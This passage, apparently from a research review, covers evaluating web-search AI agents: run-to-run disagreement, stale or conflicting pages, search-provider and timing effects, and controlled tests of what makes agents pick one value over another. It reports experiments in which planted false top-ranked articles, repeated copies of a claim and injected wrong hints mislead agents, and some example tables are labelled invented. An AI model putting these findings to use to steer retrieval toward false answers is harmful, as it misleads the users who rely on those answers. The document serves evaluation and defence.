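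Stale pages could easily make runs agree on an outdated answer. If the top search result for the space station question is the page from May 2022, ten runs may all open it and answer 258. The disagreement rate would be 0 and the agreement score 1, even though every answer would be out of date.

Low agreement between runs is still a useful warning sign. Mehta compared agreement with the confidence the model stated when asked after each run, testing how often each signal ranked a question the agent got wrong as more doubtful than one it got right. Agreement did this 65 to 74 percent of the time across three models, while stated confidence did it only 48 to 55 percent of the time, and guessing would succeed half the time. But an agreement score isn't the probability that an answer is right. Across the four models, it differed from actual accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points on average.

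### When the task is vague

A disagreement rate does not show why runs disagree either. A rate of 0.5 could come from an underspecified question about the biggest airport, from a mixture of old and new pages about same-sex marriage, or from search results that changed between runs.

Yagubyan isolated one of these causes with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each did 19 tasks ten times. Most tasks were specific, such as scheduling a 30-minute design review with Bob at 2 pm on 2 March, but four were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

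The study measured how similar the agents' tool calls were across runs. Each call includes details such as a search phrase or a date. Argument consistency is the number of details two runs share, divided by the number of distinct details across the two runs. If both runs ask for ten results but use different search phrases, they share one detail out of three, which gives 0.33. Average argument consistency was 0.72 on the specific tasks and 0.52 on the vague ones. The choice and order of tools varied less, with a similarity of 0.89 on specific tasks and 0.79 on vague ones.

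This experiment used ambiguous tasks with unambiguous evidence, so it supports the idea that underspecified questions make runs diverge, but it doesn't show how agents handle sources that contradict each other. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only four vague tasks.

Runs can make different tool calls and still reach the same answer. The consistency of the arguments passed to tools had no significant relationship with success. The choice of tools mattered more, with agents completing 90 percent of tasks correctly where their tool sequences were most alike and 61 percent where they were least alike. Measuring the answers themselves is therefore a better way to find out whether users will get conflicting ones.

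### How many runs to do

Ten runs are a sensible start for a single disputed question because they will usually reveal any common alternative answer. If the agent gives some answer 20 percent of the time, three runs will miss it about half the time, five runs a third of the time, and ten runs 11 percent of the time. If all ten answers match, other answers could still have a combined probability of up to 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Thirty matching answers lower that limit to about 10 percent.

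More runs also make the estimated disagreement rate more precise. For an agent that gives three different answers with true probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the standard error is about 0.10 with ten runs and 0.05 with thirty. Yagubyan, who used ten runs per task, recommends at least thirty for future work.

For a whole set of questions, it is usually better to add questions than runs. Mustahsan and colleagues show this for average accuracy, whose variance with *n* questions and *T* runs on each is

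$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

With a budget of 400 runs, *nT* is fixed, so only the first term can shrink, which happens as the number of questions grows. If questions differ from each other five times as much as runs do, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten questions with forty runs each. Measuring a disagreement rate requires at least two runs per question, and four or five also give a rough idea of which questions are unstable.

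The intraclass correlation needs more runs, because small samples overstate it. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with all 64. The researchers found that 8 to 16 runs were enough for the easier levels and about 32 for the hardest.

Tests need to be repeated even when the temperature is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. At temperature zero, an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across repeated passes through the problems. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance being measured. One model solved 31.4 percent of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero.

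The coding study also estimates how many runs it takes to compare two agents, or one agent before and after a change. With typical variation, detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy takes about nine passes through the full set of problems for each agent, and detecting one point takes 36. These figures assume 500 coding problems, and a smaller set of search questions would probably need more passes. When Mehta ranked the four models by accuracy using one randomly chosen run per question, the order differed 29 percent of the time from the ranking based on all ten runs.

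## Separating changes in the web from changes in the agent

An agent may give one answer in January and another in June because the pages changed, the search service ranked them differently, or the company behind the agent replaced the model. The answers may also differ when nothing has changed, because an agent's output often varies from run to run. To find the cause, a tester has to hold most of these factors fixed while varying one. Researchers have done this in four ways.

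| Held still | Left to vary | Question |
|---|---|---|
| web | the agent's random draws | How often do runs differ when the pages don't? |
| agent | search provider | Do other search results lead to other answers? |
| agent and documents | order of arrival | Can timing alone change the outcome? |
| finished answers | web | How fast do answers go out of date? |

### Repeating the agent on a still web

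In Zhai and colleagues' loop, one of the four random draws comes from the search environment. They assumed that this draw does not vary so that they could study the other three. In practice, they used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and they finished every run within 50 hours. The web was still live during that time, so a frozen web, where every run uses the same stored pages and search results, would be a stricter control.

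The researchers' agent answered 20 questions ten times in each setting. The questions came from WebWalkerQA, which tests whether agents can find information by moving through websites. The researchers raised one module's temperature to 0.5 at a single step, keeping the others at zero. They also tried raising it to 1.0, and raising it at all of the first three steps. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of pairs of runs that ended in different answers, and the second is the percentage of correct answers.

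| Module made random | Temperature | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-writing | 0.5 | 37 / 40 | 36 / 46 | 36 / 34 | 44 / 40 |
| Note-taking | 0.5 | 58 / 40 | 36 / 44 | 28 / 34 | 59 / 44 |
| State update | 0.5 | 59 / 52 | 38 / 40 | 32 / 44 | 59 / 41 |
| Query-writing | 1.0 | 51 / 36 | 43 / 42 | 34 / 50 | 49 / 50 |
| Note-taking | 1.0 | 53 / 46 | 37 / 46 | 30 / 38 | 61 / 41 |
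| State update | 1.0 | 62 / 46 | 40 / 40 | 41 / 40 | 59 / 56 |

Randomness had the largest effect when it came early. Averaged over the modules and both temperatures, 53 percent of pairs disagreed when it came at the first step, compared with about a third of pairs when it came at the third step.

Zhai and colleagues also conclude that the state update matters more than the other two modules, but the evidence for this is thinner. Averaged over the single-step settings, disagreement is 45 percent for the update and 40 percent for each of the others, a gap that could easily be chance with only 20 questions. The table also has no row in which every module stayed at zero, so some of the disagreement, even in the lowest cell, may come from numerical noise or small shifts in the search results.

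More randomness did not consistently raise or lower the agent's accuracy. Two settings with 59 percent disagreement had accuracies of 41 and 56 percent.

Runs differed more in the facts they reported than in the pages they cited. Across all settings, the average disagreement score was 0.76 for individual findings and 0.44 for citations. A language model extracted and matched the findings, about 90 per report, so imperfect matching may account for part of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that two runs often read much the same pages but report different facts from them.

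The researchers then switched to a larger model hosted by another company and tried to make an agent steadier. Lowering the temperature did not help, as 70 percent of pairs disagreed at a temperature of zero and 62 percent at one. So they changed the agent's procedure. The agent had to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed form, with separate fields such as established facts, open questions and contradictions. At early steps it also drafted several sets of search queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set.

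On 20 hard questions, the two changes together cut disagreement between answers from 62 to 38 percent and raised accuracy from 24 to 36 percent. The average score over answers, findings and citations fell from 0.69 to 0.47. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, or about a third, not the 22 percent reduction that Zhai and colleagues report.

### Changing the search provider

The reverse design keeps the agent the same and changes the source of its search results. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.4, with three commercial search services: Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. The prompt, the ten-round limit and the tool for opening pages stayed the same. On 17 May 2026, the agent answered 100 questions from SealQA-Hard once with each service. Searches for SealQA-Hard questions tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results.

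| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with a snippet that supports the reference answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Contradicting snippets for each supporting one | 0.92 | 1.87 | 2.59 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The agent's accuracy was similar with each of the three services, but the questions it got right varied. It answered 44 questions correctly with at least one service, and only 10 of those with all three.

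Some of the difference in evidence must come from the search services themselves. On 74 questions, the agent's first query was identical with all three services. On these questions, the first results included a supporting snippet 20 times with Brave, 10 with Tavily and 7 with Firecrawl. Brave also returned about three times as much snippet text as Firecrawl, so its lead may come from longer extracts rather than better ranking.

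It is harder to tell how much of the difference in answers comes from the services. Selvam and Ghosh ran each question only once per service, so the effect of changing services is mixed with variation between runs. Any two services led to different scores on 22 or 23 of the 100 questions. In the GAIA tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, two GPT-5 runs with the same search tool got different scores on 11 to 19 percent of questions. Those tests used a different model and different questions, so they are only a rough guide, but three attempts with a single service would probably also have solved noticeably more than 26 questions.

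The services also ran one after another over about two hours, so a change in the web during that time would look like a difference between services. Brave and Tavily got the same number of answers right, but the 95 percent interval for the difference between them runs from nine fewer correct answers to nine more, so they may not be equally accurate.

Changing the search provider can also leave a wrong answer unchanged. One question asked how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the American version of *The Voice* between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The reference answer is five, but the agent answered nine in all three runs, which is his total for his whole time on the show. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons while others gave the total of nine, and the agent answered without opening a page. Anyone who treated agreement across the three search providers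 as confirmation would have accepted the wrong answer.

### The same documents in a different order

Some agents send out several searches at once and start work on the first results before the rest arrive. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this timing can change what an agent finds. For each question, the agent received six documents and could run one further search in a stored collection. The search engine always returned the same five results for the same query. The answer depended on a document that was not among the six, so the agent had to use its search to find it.

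The researchers delivered the six documents in eight different orders and ran each order twice. In one condition the agent chose its next step after receiving two documents, and in another it did so after receiving all six.

To answer one question, the agent had to compare film directors' dates of death. In one run, the page that names one of the directors, K. Subash, arrived early, so the agent searched for his biography, found the date and answered correctly. In another run, that page arrived later, and the agent used its only search to find out who the director was, so it ended with his name but not his date of death.

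Two runs can differ even when the order is the same, so Ren and colleagues subtract that part:

$$\Delta = D_{\text{different orders}} - D_{\text{same order}}$$

*D* can be any measure of disagreement between two runs. For retrieved documents, it was the share of documents found in either run that were not found in both. When the agent chose its search after two documents had arrived, the excess Δ was 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points across two models and four kinds of question. When it waited for all six, little excess remained. Presenting the two early documents together in a fixed order barely reduced the excess, so it depended mainly on which documents the agent had when it chose its search.

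The subtraction can show a change that isn't visible in the overall rate. The figures below come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering 200 questions in which the agent needs one fact to find the next.

| Agent decides | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Excess (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after two documents | 14.4% | 26.6% | 12.1 | 21.5% |
| after all six | 25.2% | 26.5% | 1.3 | 38.8% |

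With different orders, runs disagreed about equally often whether the agent decided early or waited. But timing accounted for nearly half of the disagreement when the agent decided early, and almost none when it waited. A tester who measured only the overall rate would have missed this difference.

The effect also persisted in a test with a second search, where the excess in retrieved documents was 10.4 points for agents that decided early and 2.4 points for those that waited. A redesigned agent, which began each part of a question only after all the documents for that part had arrived, had an excess of at most about one point.

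Ren and colleagues chose when the agents decided, so their study shows the effects of early decisions but not how often commercial agents make them. Outside the laboratory, factors such as network speed and server load affect the order in which results arrive. In an ordinary test of repeated runs, the effect of these factors would look like randomness in the agent, although it comes from outside.

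### Old answers on a moving web

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) regraded finished answers as the web changed. Their 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a bag for under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Part of the grade depends on whether the cited pages support the agent's claims, and a language model checks those pages as they are on the day of grading. One set of answers scored 68.98 percent at first, 63.01 percent after 20 days and 61.42 percent after 30.

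Since the answers stayed the same, the 7.6-point drop must come from the web or the grader. The grader's variation looks too small to explain it. When the researchers graded one set of answers five times, the scores stayed between 85.52 and 86.26 percent.

A score may fall even if the claim is still true, because the grader treats a claim as unverified when it cannot open the page, as can happen when a site starts to block automated visitors. The method also penalises answers that were right when the agent gave them. This is deliberate, because an outdated recommendation is less useful to someone who acts on it today, but the penalty would be misplaced for a claim that states its own date, such as "279 as of March 2024".

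The researchers also ran three agents afresh on two dates 30 days apart and graded each run at about the time it finished. These scores showed no systematic decline, which suggests that the old answers had aged and the tasks had not become harder. The ranking of the three agents by average score stayed the same, but 43 of 342 comparisons between two agents on a single task came out differently the second time. Both the web and the agents' random draws differed between the two dates, so either could have caused these changes.

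### Comparing two dates

Running the agent several times on each date can separate run-to-run variation from changes that happened between the dates. In a hypothetical example, ten runs in January give answer B eight times and A twice, while ten runs in June give C seven times and B three times.

In January, 8 × 2 = 16 of the 45 pairs of runs differ, so the disagreement rate is 0.36. In June, 7 × 3 = 21 of 45 differ, which gives 0.47. Pairing every January run with every June run makes 100 pairs. These agree only when both runs answered B, which happens 8 × 3 = 24 times, so the rate across the months is 0.76. The excess is

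$$E = D_{\text{across}} - \frac{D_{\text{January}} + D_{\text{June}}}{2} = 0.76 - \frac{0.36 + 0.47}{2} \approx 0.35$$

This subtraction is the same as in the scheduler study, but compares dates instead of delivery orders. If the agent had the same chance of giving each answer in both months, runs would disagree about as often across the months as within them, and the excess would be close to zero. Here the excess is 0.35. Randomly splitting these 20 answers into two groups of ten produces an excess at least that large only about 7 times in 1,000.

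A large excess can result from an agent correctly following a change in the facts. If the true value moved from B to C in the spring, a perfect agent would answer B every time in January and C every time in June. Its disagreement within each month would be 0 and its excess would be 1. In the example, the wrong answers would then be the two As in January and the three Bs in June.

The 0.35 excess measures changes in the web only if the model, the prompt and the tools were the same on both dates, because it includes the effects of everything that changed between them. A company may put a new model behind the same product name, rewrite the agent's hidden instructions, shorten the search snippets or switch to another search provider. If pages supporting B and pages supporting C were both online in January, any of these changes could switch the agent's answer from one to the other even if the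 pages stayed the same.

If the tester stored the January pages and search results, running the June agent on them ten times can help. If it answers B seven times and A three times, the excess compared with the original January runs is about −0.03. Small samples can push the excess slightly below zero, so this result gives no sign that the agent has changed, and the web is the likely cause. If the agent instead answers A eight times and B twice, the excess is 0.32, which means the agent now treats the same evidence differently.

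In that second case, the web may have changed as well, and the total change in the answers may not equal the sum of the two effects, because a new model may respond to a new page in a way the old one would not. To separate the effects, the tester would also have to run the January agent on the June pages, which is possible only if the provider still offers the old model.

The runs for each date should also be close together. If a tester spreads the January runs over four weeks, any change in the web during those weeks counts as ordinary variation and makes the excess look too small.

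### Frozen or live

Stored pages make such comparisons possible, but researchers disagree about how well they represent the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that commercial search services change and reveal little about how they work, which makes it hard to repeat a test or compare agents fairly. Without a fixed collection of documents, it is also hard to tell how much of a result comes from the search engine and how much from the model. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) provides a repeatable search service over large public collections of web pages for similar reasons. The 2025 version of *BrowseComp-Plus* does accept that a live test can compare complete systems at a given moment.

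The argument for testing agents on the live web is that it is more realistic, since a test on a frozen copy cannot show whether an agent would find a figure published yesterday. *LiveResearchBench* has 100 tasks, which all require real-time search and took more than 1,500 hours of human work to build.

Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue in *TimeWarp* that simulated websites miss the way the web keeps changing, while the live web changes unpredictably and outside anyone's control. They therefore built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with designs from different eras of the web. The tasks and data stayed the same, so any difference in an agent's performance between versions had to come from the design. Agents that worked from images of the pages were more vulnerable to these changes. Because the facts never changed, the test does not cover outdated figures.

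In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested agents on both the live web and stored pages. In 18 of their 89 tasks, the agent has to find a single number, such as the total number of US medical device recalls in one class. Agents doing these tasks often find credible-looking numbers that are out of date or based on a slightly different definition. A typical task of this kind came with about 15,000 stored pages.

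Overall, agents performed about as well on the stored pages as on the live web, which supports using stored pages to compare average scores. The agents may still have given different answers to the same questions, because equal totals can hide different answers, as with the three search services. The researchers also collected all their results within two months, so the live web had little time to diverge from the stored copy.

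Even this frozen web is only partly frozen. When an agent searches, the system goes through five steps:

1. It sends the query to Google as a live search.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result.
3. It drops the results for which it has no copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the opening part of each stored page.
5. The agent receives the list in the usual format.

The pages therefore stay the same, but their ranking changes. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the current ranking may leak hints about which pages later proved relevant, but assume the effect is minimal. The agent may also have fewer stored pages to choose from over time, because the system probably drops more results as newer pages fill the top of Google's rankings. The *evals* page of FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, still describes the same five steps. The benchmark now has 169 tasks,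 with scores last updated in June 2026. Because the search results change, a run today does not exactly repeat a run from 2025, even on the same task.

Freezing the pages also does not change the model's prior knowledge. A newer model may have learned a later figure in training and answer with that, even though the stored pages and the reference answer both have the older one. FutureSearch faces a similar problem in its forecasting tests, where agents use stored pages to predict events whose outcomes the testers already know. Claude Opus 5 has training data up to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. Before publishing the model's scores, FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, and it got none right. This suggests the model did not simply remember the outcomes, but FutureSearch adds that more recent knowledge of the news may still have helped it search well.

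Changes in the web and changes in the agent are hardest to separate in commercial products. Bosse and colleagues could not connect products such as OpenAI's Deep Research to the stored pages, so they tested them on the live web and had to leave out the quarter of the tasks that depend on hiding pages that contain the answer. Anyone comparing conflicting answers from two such products has the same problem. The nearest substitute for stored pages is to alternate runs of the two products within a few hours and save a copy of every cited page the same day.

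## Testing what makes an agent choose one value over another

Stored pages also let a tester find out why an agent prefers one value to another. When an agent answers 279 instead of 258, the page with 279 may have ranked higher or looked more official, more pages may have given 279, or 279 may have matched the model's prior knowledge. These advantages often occur together on the live web, so a tester can't tell from ordinary runs which one decided the answer.

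### A design with swapped values

One way to separate the possible reasons for an agent's choice is to invent a quantity and swap two values for it between pages. Suppose the question is how many people work at the port of Velmarra, a fictional town. Some pages give 412 and others give 437. The model can't have learned either number in training, and neither is correct, so the results show only what the agent prefers.

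Every search returns the same four pages, with the same date and almost the same wording. The tester varies four things:

- which value the top page gives
- which value three of the four pages give
- which value appears on government sites, while the other appears on personal blogs
- which value the model seems to have guessed earlier, in a message that the tester puts into the conversation before the search

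Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations, but the eight below are enough to estimate each factor's effect. The entries show which value each factor favours. The results are invented.

| Row | Top page | Three pages | Government sites | Earlier guess | Runs answering 412, of 20 | Pairs of runs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 412 | 412 | 437 | 437 | 13 | 48% |
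| 3 | 412 | 437 | 412 | 437 | 9 | 52% |
| 4 | 412 | 437 | 437 | 412 | 11 | 52% |
| 5 | 437 | 412 | 412 | 437 | 11 | 52% |
| 6 | 437 | 412 | 437 | 412 | 13 | 48% |
| 7 | 437 | 437 | 412 | 412 | 9 | 52% |
| 8 | 437 | 437 | 437 | 437 | 3 | 27% |

The effect of a factor is the share of runs that answer 412 in the four rows where it favours 412, minus the share in the four rows where it favours 437. For rank, that is

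$$\frac{19+13+9+11}{80} - \frac{11+13+9+3}{80} = 0.65 - 0.45 = 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points. The other factors don't disturb this comparison, because each of them favours 412 in two of the four rows on either side. The same sum gives 30 points for the number of pages, 10 for government sites and 20 for the earlier guess.

Each row has a counterpart with the two values swapped, as in rows 2 and 7. An agent with no preference for either number would therefore answer 412 in about half of all runs. The tested agent answered 412 in 88 of 160 runs, or 55 percent, which is close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance.

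The standard error of each effect is about 7 points, so the 10-point effect for government sites could be chance too. Running 100 invented questions once in each row would cut the error to about 3 points and show whether the effects hold beyond one question. The tester needs all 16 combinations to learn whether one factor changes the effect of another, for instance whether the source still matters once three pages agree.

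The last column relates to the original problem of two runs giving different answers. Runs mostly agree when all four factors favour the same value, and split most evenly when the factors favour different values.

### Rank

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how a single false page at the top of the search results affects an agent. The researchers had GPT-5 write four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and used 587 questions about those worlds. To rule out lucky guesses, they removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries. Each agent answered every question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article, written by the researchers for the question's topic, at the top of its first search. The true articles stayed available, and the agent could take up to 100 rounds.

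| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents barely reacted to the contradiction. GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it, and the models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. Searching more did not guarantee a correct answer. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to put a series of regulations in order and still got it wrong.

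People who used the same search tool, without knowing which condition they were in, answered 98 percent of the questions correctly with normal results and 93 percent with the false article. The sample was small and came from one world, so this mainly shows that the questions were answerable.

Rank's share of the damage is less clear. Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in the top position, so the drop combines the effect of rank with the effect of adding a plausible, closely matching false page at all. Swapping the positions of the false article and a true one would isolate rank. The researchers call reliance on rank a hypothesis, and all six models they tested were older ones from OpenAI.

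### Relevance and type of source

A page that closely matches the question has an advantage even when its rank is no better. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a contentious yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and two real web paragraphs with opposite answers. They showed each pair in both orders and calculated a win-rate for every paragraph:

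$$\text{WR}(p) = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the model sides with } p}{\text{all comparisons of } p \text{ with an opposing paragraph}}$$

The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question raised the win-rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. Because any edit might slightly change a model's choice, they also tested adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end as a control.

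The models in that test, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old. The test also gave them no web addresses or publication dates, so it could not show whether they would have favored one publisher over another.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested exactly that on 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities and changed one fact at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. A model saw the two versions as tables, in both orders, and had to pick one. In some trials the tables had no source. In others, one table came from, say, an invented government agency and the other from an invented social media user. For a pair of facts A and B, the source preference is

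$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Subtracting the results of the trial without sources removes the effect of any preference for the value itself. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age or academic title made little difference.

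Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which one it chooses. When Schuster and colleagues asked which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often the model's answer agreed with it.

### Repetition

The preference for official sources is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired one government agency's version with a conflicting version from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

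| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| two users, each with their own table | 33.90 |
| one user, with the same table twice | 30.04 |
| two users, named above a single table | 6.17 |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model switched to it from the government's version, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared a single copy, the models kept the government's version. The models responded mainly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of people behind it. Telling them to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

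An agent could face the same problem when websites copy a figure from one another. Fifty copies of one press report may influence a model's answer more than a single official page with a newer figure.

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, measured repetition and position together. They inserted three invented names, Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth, into long Wikipedia texts as rival answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" Each name appeared once, twice or five times, in different places. The researchers then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing answer *i* as

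$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3} e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}$$

Here *x* describes how an answer appears in the text, and each coefficient in *β* gives the weight of one feature. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The ratio for five mentions compared with one was 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the three answers were otherwise equally likely, mentioning one of them five times instead of once would raise its probability from 33 percent to 97 percent with the smaller model and to 54 percent with the larger one. These ratios apply to one baseline layout, since the effect also depended on where the names appeared.

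A name's position had no consistent effect. Some models chose later names more often and others chose them less often, and the pattern changed with the layout. The paper's abstract lists recency as a consistent bias, but its detailed results show no general recency effect. The invented names also affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B had a strong bias against Zequarith, so a test has to swap its values.

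The models in Kurfalı and Östling's main experiment gave just one of the three names in 82.6 percent of their written answers. In a later talk, Kurfali (2026) calls this conflict blindness, because part of the text supports the answer but the model does not account for the rest. In a pilot with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually declined to pick one name, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

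The name a model assigned the highest probability matched its written answer only 67.9 percent of the time on average. Schuster and colleagues measured only these probabilities and allowed no reasoning, so the effects they found could be larger or smaller in an agent that writes out its answer.

Other experiments on repetition had mixed results. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) counted how many opposing documents it takes to flip a model's yes-or-no answer. With only one or two documents, independent ones were needed to start changing answers. Yet according to a summary of the study in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), paraphrases of a single document could flip a belief more readily than the same number of independent documents. The second paper also cites CUE-R, an experiment in which exact duplicates of a retrieved item left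 overall accuracy unchanged. Repetition may matter mostly as a tiebreaker when another page gives a rival answer.

### Text or database entry

A search can also return structured data alongside prose. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictQA, a benchmark in which the two conflict. The structured data came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City".

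For 802 questions, either the text or the triples alone were enough to find the answer. The researchers made the triples false in one condition and the text false in the other, so only one format gave the right answer each time. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of all right answers that it lists. GPT-5.1 scored 90.17 when everything was true, 68.45 when the text was false and 46.74 when the triples were false. Scores for all 12 models fell more with false triples than with false text.

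These F1 scores partly obscure how the models answered, because an answer that lists one right and one wrong value still earns 67. In one example, GPT-4o listed both New York City and Los Angeles as Nixon's place of death. The share of GPT-5.1's answers that were exactly right fell further than its F1 score, from 87 percent to 32 percent with false triples.

Zhao and colleagues report the same preference for triples on questions that required combining both formats, but their own scores don't support this, because false text lowered F1 more than false triples did for eight of the 12 models. The conditions also differed in how much evidence they supplied, so these questions don't isolate the effect of format.

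Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the results of 11 models when the triples were false, but it made some weaker models worse when the text was false, because they treated longer and more detailed text as more reliable. Reordering the evidence changed F1 by almost 20 points for the small model Qwen3 8B, but by about 5 points or less for the three reasoning models.

The researchers also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first lists every candidate answer with a short explanation and then chooses one. GPT-4o's score rose from 54.39 to 63.31 when the triples were false and fell from 70.43 to 63.68 when the text was false. The two scores ended up almost equal, so the prompt seems to have removed the preference for triples without helping the model identify the true version, which it could have done only from what it already knew.

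### Unreliability by degrees

The experiments so far mostly compare one fixed arrangement with another. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) instead varied how often a search returned a bad document. They replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They separately controlled the share of documents that looked trustworthy, the share that were relevant and the share that were true, setting each to 0, 50 or 100 percent. Twelve systems each answered 400 questions under seven combinations of these settings, for 33,600 runs in total.

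Several agents ignored obvious warning signs, such as web addresses from a list of fake news sites. Search-R1, a small open-weight agent, was right 78 to 80 percent of the time however suspicious the documents looked. Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time and kept the other two at 100 percent, so the suspicious-looking documents were still true. Ignoring the warning signs was therefore not a mistake in this test, and the test can't show whether an agent would use them to reject a false page.

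GPT-5 mini was more cautious. At its low reasoning setting, it declined to answer 22.5 percent of the time with suspicious documents, up from 14.0 percent. At the high setting it kept searching, and the share of runs that used up all 100 tool calls rose from 32.0 to 62.7 percent.

False documents misled agents more often than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open deep-research model, gave a wrong answer in 33.8 percent of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59.1 percent when every document was false. A false page is harder to recognise than an irrelevant one because it appears to answer the question.

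When given only false documents, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting still answered 60 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It must have relied on prior knowledge, because scores fell almost to zero on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which models could rarely answer from memory. A tester who sees an agent answer correctly despite a false page should therefore first ask the same question without search, to check whether the model can answer it from memory.

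Rousseau and colleagues also score agents on whether they hold back at the right time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining to answer, or running out of tool calls, earns

$$1 - \rho, \qquad \rho = T \times R \times F$$

where *T*, *R* and *F* are the shares of documents that looked trustworthy, were relevant and were true. When half of the documents are false and the rest of the conditions are good, declining earns 0.5. Under the worst conditions, the systems were right 30 percent of the time on average but scored 0.60, because many of them avoided giving an unsupported answer.

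### What the model believed beforehand

A model's prior knowledge can also affect what an agent searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where agents' search terms came from and found that more than half of the queries used ideas that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in the search results. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

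The agents did not always rely on prior knowledge, though. The researchers removed all supporting documents from a stored collection and left the misleading and irrelevant ones. Without any search tool, six models got an average of 26.1 percent of the questions right in at least one of four tries. When they could search the reduced collection, the average fell to 6.2 percent. The agents seem to have abandoned correct guesses when they found nothing to confirm them.

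To rule out prior knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older set of hard browsing questions. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, which fits nine of the 11 models. People solved 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of the old ones, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. The drop suggests that models earn part of their score on older questions by checking guesses that are already right.

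A more direct test is to give an agent a wrong answer before it searches. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked models questions from BrowseComp-Plus without letting them search and recorded a wrong answer. They then put that answer back into the conversation as a tentative guess and let the agent search. For two open-weight models, the share of runs that ended in that wrong answer rose from 2 to 10 percent (Qwen3.5) and from 3 to 21 percent (Nemotron).

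The hint did not clearly reduce accuracy. Qwen3.5 fell from 29 to 26 percent correct, while Nemotron rose from 13 to 19 percent. In many runs the hint probably replaced a different wrong answer or no answer. The figures also understate the influence of prior belief, because in most cases the wrong answer was the model's own, and the model still tended toward it without the hint.

### Failing to find, open or choose

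An agent can settle on the wrong value because the right page never appeared in its search results, it never opened that page, or it read the page and still chose another value. Logs from the hint experiment show two agents making the same kind of error in different ways. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the wrong hint, eight had the right page in their results, but only three opened it. Of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the wrong hint, none had found the right page.

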